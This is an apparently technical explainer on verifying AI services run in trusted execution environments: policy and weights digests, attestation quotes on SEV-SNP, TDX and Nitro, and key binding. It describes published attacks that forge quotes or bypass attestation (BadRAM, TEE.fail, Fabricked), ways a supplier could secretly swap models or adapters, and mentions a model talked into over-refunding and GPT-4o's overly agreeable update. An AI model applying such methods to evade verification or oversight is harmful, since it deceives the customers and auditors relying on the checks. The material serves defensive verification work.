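A field labelled "policy hash" can refer to different kinds of policy. An execution policy controls which containers and commands may run inside the TEE, and it is separate from the AI's behaviour policy and the verifier's appraisal policy. In Microsoft's sample token, `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` holds the digest of the execution policy, while `x-ms-policy-hash` identifies the appraisal policy of Microsoft's attestation service. Neither digest would change if the supplier edited a separate file of refund rules.

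The digest of an execution policy is the one most closely tied to enforcement. In the Azure design, a measured program called the guest agent starts the containers and checks the policy before it attaches a layer, creates a container, runs a command or takes any other controlled action. *Confidential Container Groups* argues by induction that every later state of the containers results from permitted actions, because the quote covers the agent and the policy at the start and the agent takes only permitted actions. In the article's benchmarks, which included a server running a machine-learning model, enforcement added about 1 per cent or less overhead beyond that of SEV-SNP. However, a permitted action can still be harmful, as when the policy lists a container with a back door and the agent starts it.

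An execution policy's strength also depends on what its rules don't check. According to its documentation, an older version of Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, let containers start in any order or not at all, allowed environment variables to be missing, and did not check the integrity of most attached volumes. Any of these gaps might defeat a carelessly built refund limit. The host could leave out a container that reviews large refunds, or omit a variable so that its default value of 5,000 applies. If the policy file arrived on an unchecked volume, the host could replace it.

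The bank's refund limit is part of the behaviour policy, which the application has to enforce. If the supplier raises the limit from 500 to 5,000, the policy digest changes, but it would also change if the supplier corrected a spelling mistake, so the bank has to read the new file to tell which happened.

Even then, the bank knows only which file the program hashed. The program might compute that digest for the record and take its refund limit from somewhere else. To connect the file with actual refunds, the measured software needs steps such as these:

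```
data = read_once("policy.json")
if sha256(data) != expected_digest:
    stop()
policy = parse(data)

for each refund:
    if amount > policy.refundLimit:
        require_human_approval()
```

The quote must cover the expected digest, for instance through the measured configuration. Otherwise, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too. As with a DSSE payload, the program must parse the same bytes it checked, or the host could swap the file between the check and the parse. The program must stop if the digests don't match, not merely produce a warning. If it can reload its policy while running, it must repeat the check and issue a new record each time it does.

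The final two lines make the number a limit, and they have to cover every route by which a refund can reach the payment system. To confirm that they do, the bank or an auditor must read the source code and check that the measured program was built from it.

Some behaviour rules are harder to enforce than a numeric limit. If the refund limit were only a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never approve a refund above 500", measured code could guarantee that the model received the sentence but not that it obeyed. A persistent customer might talk the model into a larger refund.

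Spina and colleagues recommend hashing the files that contain system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as the service loads them. If developers write these rules into the program itself, the image digest covers them, but it also changes whenever any other part of the program changes. The draft therefore advises developers to keep the rules in separate files. The bank could then tell a policy change from an ordinary software update, provided that the program checks the files as described above.

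A version label is much weaker evidence than a digest. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for signed receipts of individual model responses. The required `policy_version` field holds free text such as `policy-2026.02`, and the proposal describes it as informational. A supplier could raise a refund limit in its policy without changing the label, and its signatures would remain valid. Labels are still useful for finding a document in an archive, and the digest can then confirm that it is the right one.

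Publishing a policy digest can also expose a policy the supplier wants to keep secret. SHA-256 is impractical to reverse, but an outsider can guess the input and compare digests. Suppose a rival knows everything in the policy file except the refund limit, which it knows is a whole number up to a million. The rival can hash all million possibilities on a laptop in seconds. A long policy with many unknown parts is much harder to guess, although anyone with a leaked draft could check whether it is genuine.

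The usual remedy is a salt, a random value *r* that the supplier puts in front of the policy before hashing:

*d* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *policy*)

Here ‖ means concatenation. If the salt *r* is 32 random bytes and stays secret, the rival can no longer check guesses about the policy against the digest. The supplier publishes *d* and gives *r* and the policy to an auditor, who recomputes the digest. If the supplier uses a new salt for each release, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy has changed. Reusing the salt lets them see changes but still prevents them from checking guesses.

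### Model weights

To use a weights digest, the two companies first have to agree on which files make up the model. Tsyrulnikov defines three schemes. `sha256-single` hashes one file of weights. `sha256-concat` joins several weight files in alphabetical order by name and hashes the result. `sha256-manifest` hashes a list of the files' individual digests, which may cover other files as well as the weights. The program inside the TEE writes the digest into the receipt and can name the scheme. If it leaves the scheme out, a verifier can compare the digest with a known value but cannot reliably recompute it from the files.

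Joining files before hashing them creates the ambiguity that DSSE avoids by including lengths. If someone moves the last byte of one file to the start of the next, the digest stays the same. With model weights, this would probably produce a file that fails to load, not a useful attack. A manifest avoids the problem and also shows which file changed.

A digest of the weights alone does not cover the tokeniser, the component that converts text into numbered word fragments and back. If someone edits the tokeniser to swap the numbers for "approve" and "deny", the customer reads "approve" when the model produces the number that originally meant "deny", even though the weights are unchanged. Spina and colleagues recommend that the model's publisher sign a manifest covering the weights, the tokeniser and the model's configuration.

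Adapters are another common omission. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the main file untouched. In LoRA, a widely used method, the software replaces a matrix of weights *W* with

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter of this kind could make the refund assistant more willing to approve doubtful claims, and the digest of the main file would still match. The manifest therefore has to list the adapters, and the configuration has to record which of them the service applies.

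Spina and colleagues note that model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and they consider the delay from hashing them at start-up unacceptable. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing 100 gigabytes would take 50 seconds, which might be tolerable for a machine that runs for weeks but not for one that starts on demand. They propose authenticated encryption instead, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. They consider this an equivalent assurance of integrity.

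That is true of tampering by someone without the key. A supplier that holds the key could encrypt a different model, and decryption would succeed. The bank therefore also needs a digest, which Spina and colleagues recommend recording. But if the digest covers the encrypted file, encrypting the same weights again will usually change it, and the bank cannot compare it with a digest that the model's developer published for the unencrypted files. With a hash tree like the one in dm-verity, the software can instead check each block of the unencrypted weights as it loads, and the record needs only the root hash.

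Tsyrulnikov warns that a model hash does not by itself prove that the service loaded or ran the files. A program could hash the advertised model and answer customers with a cheaper one. As with the policy, the bank needs evidence that measured code loads the same bytes it hashes.

Even then, the service may run with weights that differ from those in the file. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides the weight by a step size and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2, which stands for 0.2. If the supplier quantises the model in advance, it creates a new file with a new digest. If the serving software quantises it while loading, the digest on record still matches the original file, but the service uses the rounded weights to generate replies.

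Other optimisations can change the results slightly because computers round after each arithmetic operation. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Serving software that adds numbers in a different order can therefore make the model choose a different word when two words have nearly equal scores. So the configuration digest should cover the numerical precision and optimisation settings, and the image digest should cover the serving software. Comparing these digests can reveal a change, but testing the optimised model is the only way to find out whether it matters.

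### Names and fingerprints from providers

Customers of most commercial models have no digests and rely on the provider's name for the model. That name can stay the same while the service changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it shortly before could not know whether their findings still applied.

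An older version of OpenAI's API also returns a more detailed label with each reply, the `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the reply. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint stays constant for a given model name. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent repeated batches of 100 identical requests to each of six model names, always with the same account and settings, and collected 69,600 fingerprints.

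Every model name returned many different fingerprints. The dated version `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` was the most stable, with 37, while the general name `gpt-4.1` had 223. For each name, even the most frequent fingerprint appeared in fewer than one in five replies. Some fingerprints appeared under two names. `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shared 121, and `gpt-4.1` and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` shared 156.

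The overlaps occurred only between a general name and a dated version of the same model, as expected if the general name pointed to that version, so they do not suggest that OpenAI passed off one model as another. The variation under dated names matters more, because researchers and auditors widely treat those names as fixed. However, OpenAI has not published exactly what makes a fingerprint change. A new value might mean different weights or only a different group of servers, and the study compared fingerprints without testing whether the model's behaviour had changed.

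An auditor could not determine from the names and fingerprints whether an earlier safety test still applied. Separate digests from measured code would help show which component had changed. If the image digest had changed but the weights, policy and configuration digests had not, the auditor could start by checking the serving software.

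## What the hardware attests and how attackers have undermined it

A digest from measured code depends on a first measurement, which the supplier must not be able to write. In a protected virtual machine, the processor takes that measurement before any of the supplier's code runs.

### From launch to quote

Suppose the refund assistant runs in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine on a rented server. The cloud company's host software has to start the machine, although SEV-SNP treats that software as a possible attacker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the host passes the machine's initial memory, page by page, to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware. For each page, the Secure Processor computes a new digest by hashing a short record that contains the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's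 address, type and access permissions. The digest becomes final when the launch ends, and every later quote from that machine includes it as the measurement.

The measurement usually covers the virtual firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up options, a small initial file system, and the starting state of each virtual processor. An auditor computing the reference value in advance therefore needs to know how many virtual processors the machine will have, and also needs byte-for-byte copies of the software, because even a different build timestamp would change the result.

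The measurement does not directly cover files the machine later reads from disk, but the start-up options can contain the root hash of a dm-verity tree, which the measured kernel can use to check those files.

Once running, the virtual machine requests a quote from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel that the host cannot read. The request includes 64 bytes of report data, which the virtual machine can use to tie a key to the quote. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, firmware versions and settings, then signs the quote with a key derived from secrets in the chip. The signature shows that a genuine AMD chip produced the quote. Anyone who rents such a chip can get a valid quote for their own software, so the verifier must also compare the quote's contents with its reference values.

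By the time the bank reads a quote with the wrong measurement, the wrong software is already running. SEV-SNP has an optional safeguard called an identity block, in which the machine's owner signs the expected measurement before launch. If the actual measurement differs, the Secure Processor does not complete the launch. Later quotes include a digest of the owner's signing key, which the verifier should check because the host could leave out the identity block.

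### Registers and event logs

Some platforms also have measurement registers, which software can add to while the machine runs. A register starts at zero, and software cannot write a value into it directly. It can only submit a digest, which the hardware combines with the current value:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

A toy hash function shows the effect. Let H read its input as a four-digit number, divide by 97 and return the remainder. Suppose the kernel's digest is 41 and the refund program's is 73:

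```
Kernel, then program:   H(00‖41) = 41    H(41‖73) = 4173 mod 97 = 02
Program, then kernel:   H(00‖73) = 73    H(73‖41) = 7341 mod 97 = 66
```

The same two digests give 02 in one order and 66 in the other. Real registers use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-384, so nobody can feasibly find further digests that return a register to an earlier value. If each layer records the next one before starting it, a malicious program can add entries but cannot erase the record of its own loading.

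A final value of 02 does not show which events led to it, so the machine also keeps an event log, a list of the submitted digests with descriptions. The verifier starts from 00, applies the rule to 41 and then 73, and compares the result with the register value in the quote. If someone has deleted the last entry, the replay ends at 41 and the comparison fails, so the log needs no signature of its own.

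After replaying the log, the verifier compares each digest with its reference values. It should not rely on the log's descriptions, because a log can replay correctly even if another file's digest is labeled `policy.json`.

### AWS Nitro, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

The three main CPU platforms divide the measurements differently:

| | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
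| Software at launch | PCR0: whole image; PCR1: kernel and boot files; PCR2: application | MRTD: initial memory, usually the virtual firmware | Launch measurement: initial memory and processor state |
| Later stages and settings | Outside PCR0 to PCR2 | RTMR0: firmware settings and hardware description; RTMR1: boot loader and kernel; RTMR2: start-up options and initial file system; RTMR3: free for applications | Host data: 32 bytes that the host sets at launch |
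| Signer | AWS's Nitro system | Quoting program on the host, in its own protected memory | AMD Secure Processor |
| Certificate chain ends at | AWS | Intel | AMD |

If the supplier changed only its refund program in a Nitro enclave, PCR0 and PCR2 would change and PCR1 would stay the same. On TDX, MRTD would typically stay the same too, because it covers the firmware. A verifier that checked only MRTD would therefore miss the change. What each RTMR records depends on a convention that the firmware and boot software follow, so the verifier has to know which software filled them. SEV-SNP has no such registers in its quote. It puts more into the single launch measurement, and many systems put a configuration digest in its host data field.

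An attacker can defeat all of this through an input that no measurement covers. When a machine starts, the host gives the operating system a description of the hardware in a format called ACPI. This description can contain small programs for the kernel to run. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host uses these programs to insert its own code into the kernel. The launch measurement still matches because it does not include the ACPI programs. On TDX, the firmware can record the ACPI description in RTMR0, but this helps only if the verifier has trustworthy reference values for it.

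Nitro differs from Intel's and AMD's designs in what it protects against. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on TEEs in blockchain networks, Nitro does not encrypt memory as those designs do, and it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. It separates the enclave from the customer's administrators and from other customers. If the supplier rents from AWS, a Nitro quote can therefore help the bank check the supplier, but the bank has to trust AWS. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for its QingTian enclaves, whose certificate chain ends at Huawei's root.

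### Firmware versions and the debug flag

The right software may still be exposed if it runs on faulty firmware. A quote therefore contains the version of the trusted computing base (TCB). On AMD, the TCB includes the Secure Processor's firmware and the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls its instructions. The verifier sets a minimum version and rejects anything older. On Intel, the verifier's software compares the reported versions with a list from Intel and returns a status such as "UpToDate".

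A machine with faulty firmware might lie about its version, so AMD makes the signing key depend on the version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed *S*₂₅₅ and computes the seed for each lower version by hashing:

*S*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*S*ᵥ)

The chip gives version 10 of the firmware the seed *S*₁₀. An attacker who takes over that version can compute *S*₉, but computing *S*₁₁ would require reversing the hash function. The attacker can therefore sign quotes only for version 10 or older, and an up-to-date verifier rejects those quotes. AMD repeats this for several layers of firmware. The scheme depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can compute the keys for every version.

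An AMD quote contains more than one version number. After an update, a machine may run new firmware while still signing with the key for the old version, until AMD's certificate for the new key is available. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to apply their minimum to the reported version, which is the one the signing key corresponds to. Recent quotes also list which protections against known flaws are active, so a verifier can check for them directly.

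The debug flag shows whether the host may inspect the machine. Developers need this access for testing, but in production it would let the host read customers' prompts. On SEV-SNP and TDX, a machine in debug mode can have the same launch measurement as a protected one, so a verifier that doesn't also check the flag would accept it. A Nitro enclave in debug mode instead reports zeros in its measurement registers, which won't match any real reference value.

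### The GPU's separate report

A CPU quote contains no measurement of the GPU, which has its own memory, firmware and settings, including the switch for its confidential mode. A machine with a valid TDX or SEV-SNP quote could send every prompt to an unprotected GPU, unless the measured software prevents this.

The supplier also has a reason to leave the protection off, since it slows the model. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary virtual machine and GPU with a TDX machine and a GPU in confidential mode, using a language model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H200. Protection reduced throughput by 35 to 63 per cent, and the loss was smallest when the GPU handled many requests at once.

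To attest an Nvidia GPU, software in the virtual machine sends it a nonce, a fresh random value. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements, signed with a key it creates at each startup. A permanent key inside the device signs the new key, and Nvidia's certificates authenticate the permanent key. The verifier checks this chain and checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions and compares them with the measurements in the report.

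The verifier now has two valid reports from two manufacturers, but they might describe different machines or different times. Spina and colleagues propose deriving both nonces from the same inputs, for instance the public key of the customer's connection and the verifier's own random challenge:

GPU nonce = H(public key ‖ challenge)

The verifier knows both inputs, so it can calculate the nonce and check that the GPU's report contains it. This prevents the supplier from reusing an old GPU report or one from another customer's session. Spina and colleagues require eight reports from a server with eight GPUs, and the whole machine fails if any one of them fails.

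A shared nonce does not prove that the GPU is in the same machine as the CPU. A dishonest operator could send the nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and return that GPU's report. The measured software inside the virtual machine is meant to prevent this by requesting the report from the GPU it uses and setting up an encrypted link to it. The GPU evidence therefore depends on the CPU quote being trustworthy.

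### Three types of trust anchor

A verifier can check the hardware's signature itself or rely on someone else to check it. Spina and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In a *silicon-rooted* arrangement, the certificate chain leads directly to the chip maker's public root, and no online service makes a judgement. The bank would be using this arrangement if it checked an AMD quote with its own software and a stored copy of AMD's root key.

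In a *provider-mediated* arrangement, such as the one on Microsoft's Azure, the cloud company supplies a certificate in the chain or checks the hardware's evidence and issues a signed result. According to the essay on blockchain networks, the MRTD of an Azure TDX machine covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and that layer reports the measurements of the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but customers have no reproducible build to confirm that it matches the running version.

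In a *vendor-service-mediated* arrangement, the chip maker runs the checking service. Intel's Trust Authority, which Cohere uses, is an example. The bank then trusts Intel both to make sound chips and to run an online service correctly.

One machine can combine these types, for instance a silicon-rooted CPU quote with an Nvidia service's verdict on the GPU. Spina and colleagues ask suppliers to disclose the type of each piece of evidence but do not rank the types. Someone who did not choose the cloud company and does not want to trust it will usually prefer silicon-rooted evidence. But a cloud company's signature can also show that the machine is in that company's data centre, which the chip maker's signature does not.

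### Attacks through the memory modules

All these checks assume that the chip measures correctly and keeps its keys secret. Since late 2024, researchers have shown that assumption to be false several times, mostly by tampering with memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, but anyone with physical access to the machine can reach the sockets that hold them.

BadRAM, an attack that European researchers published in December 2024, exploits a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. If the chip reports a false size, two addresses can refer to the same physical memory, and an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. The equipment costs about $10, and on some modules software can change the reported size without physical access. On SEV-SNP, the researchers could make the Secure Processor sign a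 quote with the expected measurement for a machine whose software they had altered. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up, and AMD's quotes now show whether that check was completed. Intel's current server TEEs already had defences against this kind of attack.

In autumn 2025, the Battering RAM attack got around AMD's new check. It uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The researchers built theirs for about $50. The interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates duplicate addresses only afterwards. On machines with older DDR4 memory, the attack works against SEV-SNP and SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It again allowed an attacker to defeat AMD's attestation.

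The other two attacks of 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observe the traffic between processor and memory. They succeed because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats and, with enough knowledge of the program, work out what the value is. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up that protection on servers to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

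WireTap attacked SGX on DDR4 machines. With less than $1,000 of equipment, it extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes and forged SGX quotes that Intel's verification software accepted. It then used a forged quote to join a test version of the Secret blockchain network and obtain the secret seed that the network's nodes share.

TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory, and so to TDX. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted a certified signing key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate". The key let them sign SGX and TDX quotes containing any measurements they liked, for software running without any protection.

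The forged quotes also undermined GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues targeted Phala's dstack software and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Their chat interface for a language model passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any TEE. The GPU's report was genuine, but the CPU quote no longer guaranteed that honest software had requested it.

The result on AMD was more limited. Chuang and colleagues did not extract AMD's attestation key, which the Secure Processor keeps outside ordinary memory. They did extract signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, even with AMD's latest protection against this kind of observation. If the refund assistant signed its records with a key in protected memory, an attacker might steal that key and use it to sign false records elsewhere, and a genuine AMD quote would still attest to the key.

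### Why the vendors call physical attacks out of scope

Intel's reply to the researchers, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned and restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

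The vendors' position is consistent with their published designs. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company that controls the host software, but not against one that physically attacks the machine. Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a large data centre with guards, cameras and restricted access, where an intruder would have to install equipment on a live server and remove it unnoticed. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs because their users do not want to trust the operator.

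Vendors sometimes release protections against attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD still released firmware against it in December 2025 and added a bit to the quote to show that the protection is present. A verifier should therefore check which attacks the installed version addresses, whatever the vendor's general policy.

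### Attacks by software alone in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that requires control of the host's software but no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* reports that it succeeded every time and gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory. The host interferes with how the chip routes memory traffic during start-up, so a table meant to block the host's access is not set up correctly. The researchers could forge quotes and run a victim's machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host, so AMD could not call this attack out of scope. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has responded to attacks on its firmware and microcode with updates that carry higher version numbers,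 so verifiers can reject unpatched machines.

Shen and Qin's own attack, from May 2026, shows how that remedy can fail. It affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and requires control of the host and its firmware storage but no special equipment. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor under old firmware, using a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. A second weakness then let them recover the chip's root seed. With that seed they could compute the signing key for every firmware version and forge quotes that appeared to come from a fully updated machine.

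AMD published a security brief about the first step. It responded to the second by saying that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attacker first had to exploit a flaw that was already public. That is correct, but it does not address the main concern. AMD introduced version-dependent keys to prevent an attacker who breaks old firmware from impersonating new firmware, and they fail to prevent this on Milan.

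A minimum firmware version therefore gives the bank little protection against an attacker who has extracted a Milan chip's seed. The bank could refuse all Milan processors instead. AMD uses separate intermediate certificates for each processor family, so a quote signed with a Milan chip's key cannot pass as one from a later generation. But the bank would also reject honest suppliers with Milan servers.

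### When the operator is the party under suspicion

Physical attacks are a smaller concern for the bank if its supplier rents servers in a large cloud company's data centre, because the supplier's staff cannot open those machines without help from an insider. If the supplier owns its servers, or an AI company serves a model from its own data centre, the party being checked through the quote also controls the hardware, so it can attack the machines without having to get past guards, hurry or hide.

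A dishonest supplier also does not need to attack every machine, because on Intel one extracted key can sign any number of false quotes. The supplier could extract the key from a single genuine server and run an altered refund assistant on ordinary machines elsewhere. The bank would receive quotes with the right measurements, an up-to-date firmware status and a valid certificate chain to Intel.

The bank cannot learn from the standard quotes where a machine is or who controls it. The essay on blockchain networks gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its TDX machines, but when the essay was written it did not sign a statement that a particular processor was in one of its data centres. Anyone could run the same firmware on a TDX server at home and get the same firmware measurements. Azure's certificate chain and AWS's Nitro quotes do identify the cloud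 company.

### What location evidence can add

Several proposals aim to supply the missing information by listing known machines. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation issues a certificate for each processor it manages, containing the chip's unique identifier. The verifier checks the ordinary quote, then compares the identifier in the organisation's certificate with the one in the quote or the chip maker's certificate. If an attacker steals a key from a server in their own lab, the chip maker's certificate still ties that key to the lab server's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The design also covers SGX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, which Sakurai had to test on an emulator.

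Intel's similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, works only with Intel processors. AMD can issue cloud companies a signing key whose certificate names the company but omits the chip's identifier, so the verifier learns which company is responsible but not which machine it is checking. A group called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that particular machines are where their operators say they are. These visits provide an independent check, but they are difficult to do on a large scale.

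The value of a certificate of this kind depends on who issues it. If a cloud company certifies the server that the bank's supplier rents, the bank gains evidence that the supplier cannot tamper with the hardware. If the supplier certifies its own servers, the bank learns only that the supplier, the party it wanted to check, controls them. An outside witness would help in that case, but a single visit cannot rule out later tampering.

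Location evidence also fails if an attacker can extract a key without touching the machine. Someone who gained full control of a Milan server inside a certified data centre could extract its root seed using software and then forge quotes from anywhere, and the chip's identifier would still match the organisation's list. A second-hand server carries a related risk, because a previous owner may have kept its key. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity when the organisation first installs it, where the hardware allows this.

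Location evidence also would not reveal that a government had ordered the cloud company to provide access. According to the essay on blockchain networks, such access would draw less attention than a physical attack, since the company could capture data outside the TEE and might be forbidden to tell its customers.

### Revocation and firmware updates

When a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject quotes signed with that key. An attacker who keeps the theft secret can go on using the key. Sakurai points out that a vendor may take time to act on a report, so TEE Anchor lets the organisation revoke its own certificate for a machine immediately, which it can also do when it sells a server. Revoking every processor vulnerable to TEE.fail would be impractical because the attack affects nearly all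 current server TEEs.

Firmware updates can fix flaws in firmware, as AMD's start-up check did for BadRAM, but they cannot replace the memory encryption built into a processor. The weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail therefore remains on fully updated machines. An update also does not make earlier quotes trustworthy, because an attacker may have forged them before the flaw was fixed.

Many blockchain networks that rely on TEEs were meant to admit any machine with a valid quote, wherever it was. The WireTap paper recommended that such networks require further permission as well. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had additional controls over who could run a machine or added them afterwards.

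## Tying a record to a machine, a time and a connection

A genuine quote from an uncompromised chip can still accompany a false record. The bank's supplier could rent one TDX machine, start the approved refund assistant on it and obtain a quote with the right measurements. It could then serve customers from an ordinary server running altered software that signs the records with its own key. The bank checks the quote against Intel's certificates and the record against the public key that the supplier sent with it. Both signatures verify, but the bank has learned only that the approved software ran on some TDX machine and that someone holds the key that signed the record.

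The quote's digest in the bank's record does not tie the record to a machine, because anyone with a copy of a quote can hash it and sign the result. Tsyrulnikov describes a version of this attack, called key substitution, in which an intruder copies the signing key out of a TEE, obtains a new quote, perhaps for different software, and signs records that contain the new quote's digest. In March, Reddy (2026) warned the IETF about the same weakness in secure web connections. If a verifier validates the quote and the private key independently, an attacker can substitute one key for another.

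### Putting the key in the quote

Key binding connects a signed record to a quote by proving that the signing key belongs to the software measured in the quote. When the refund assistant starts, it creates a key pair in protected memory, hashes the public key and requests a quote with that digest as the report data. The hardware signs the report data together with the measurements. The bank verifies the quote, checks the measurements, hashes the public key it used to verify the record, and compares the result with the report data. The comparison fails if the record was signed with a key from the supplier's ordinary server.

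The comparison is only as trustworthy as the measured software. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware signs report data without interpreting it. A valid quote therefore does not show how the software generated its key, or that nobody else has a copy. The quote would look the same if the approved program loaded its key from a file the supplier provided. An auditor has to read the source code to rule this out.

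Non-malicious software can also generate a weak key. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. An attacker who could predict those numbers could compute the private key without entering the TEE, though Sardar and colleagues do not claim that anyone has broken an attested service this way.

The quote must tie the key to the software as well as to the machine. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a failure in Constellation, a product from Edgeless Systems that runs groups of confidential machines. Constellation tied the key's digest to a machine's TPM, a security component that holds measurement registers, but not to the values in those registers. A cloud-company insider with enough privileges could therefore add a machine they controlled to a customer's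 group.

### The TDX and Nitro methods

Tsyrulnikov's July 2026 proposal for signed receipts specifies what to put in a TDX quote's report data. The software joins seven items in a fixed order and hashes them with SHA-512, whose 64-byte output exactly fills the field:

| Item | Bytes in the hashed string |
|---|---|
| Domain label, `cyntrisec-tdx-envelope-v2` | 4 + 25 |
| Platform, for example `gcp-cs-tdx` | 4 + 10 |
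| Protocol version | 4 |
| Public key for the connection | 4 + 32 |
| Public key for signing receipts | 4 + 32 |
| Nonce | 4 + 32 |
| Flag for further platform evidence | 1, or 1 + 32 with a digest of that evidence |

With these values, the string is 156 bytes long, or 188 with the optional digest. Each "4 +" counts the length written before an item. As in DSSE, these lengths prevent two different sets of items from producing the same string. The version and the flag have fixed sizes and need no length. The label separates this use of the hash from any other, and the fixed order prevents a connection key from passing as a signing key.

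A digest does not reveal its inputs, so the supplier has to send them alongside the quote. The bank recomputes the SHA-512 digest from these inputs and rejects the quote if the result differs from the report data. It must also check that the nonce is the one it sent and that the signing key is the one that verified the record. Otherwise the supplier could send an old quote with its old inputs, and the digest would still match.

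AWS Nitro needs less work because its quote has a `user_data` field that can hold the 32-byte public key itself, so the bank does not have to recompute anything. The bank verifies Amazon's signature, reads the key from the field and uses it to check the record. However, a bare key does not show its purpose. Tsyrulnikov also allows the field to hold a structure that contains the key.

On both platforms, Tsyrulnikov requires a single quote to contain both the key binding and the measurements that the receipt reports. Otherwise, the supplier could pair the approved machine's measurements with a key from a machine running something else. Tsyrulnikov's own software meets this rule on Nitro but not yet on TDX, where receipts refer to a quote made at start-up and a separate quote carries the signing key. Under the proposal, those TDX receipts therefore do not count as evidence that a TEE produced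 them.

### Why the key needs a single purpose

If the refund assistant also used its key to sign login challenges, an attacker could obtain a signature on a forged record, as with an ordinary DSSE key. The forgery would be more convincing here because the quote links the key to the measured software, and the bank treats every record signed with that key as produced by that software.

Tsyrulnikov therefore restricts the attested key to signing receipts. Software must use other keys to secure connections, issue login tokens or sign logs, each attested separately or derived under its own label. This is why the TDX recipe has one key for the connection and another for receipts.

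### Nonces, timestamps and counters

Key binding does not establish when anything happened. A supplier that ran the approved software for one day could keep that day's quote and present it for months. Designers use three kinds of value to address this:

| Value | Who chooses it | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Verifier | The signature came after the verifier chose the nonce | Convinces only the party that issued it |
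| Timestamp | Software in the TEE | The software's own account of the time | The clock or the software may be wrong |
| Counter | Software in the TEE | The order of records within one run | It restarts with the software and gives no time |

If the bank sends 32 random bytes at 10:00:00 and receives a quote containing them at 10:00:02, the hardware must have signed the quote in those two seconds, because nobody could have predicted the bytes. Tsyrulnikov requires a nonce with at least 64 bits of randomness, provided by the party that checks it. A nonce picked by the supplier would not show when the hardware signed the quote.

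A repeated nonce is equally useless. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a 2026 flaw in Keylime, a tool for monitoring machines through attestation. One of Keylime's protocols used the same built-in nonce every time. An attacker with full control of a machine could collect valid quotes before tampering with it, then send those old quotes to the verifier afterward.

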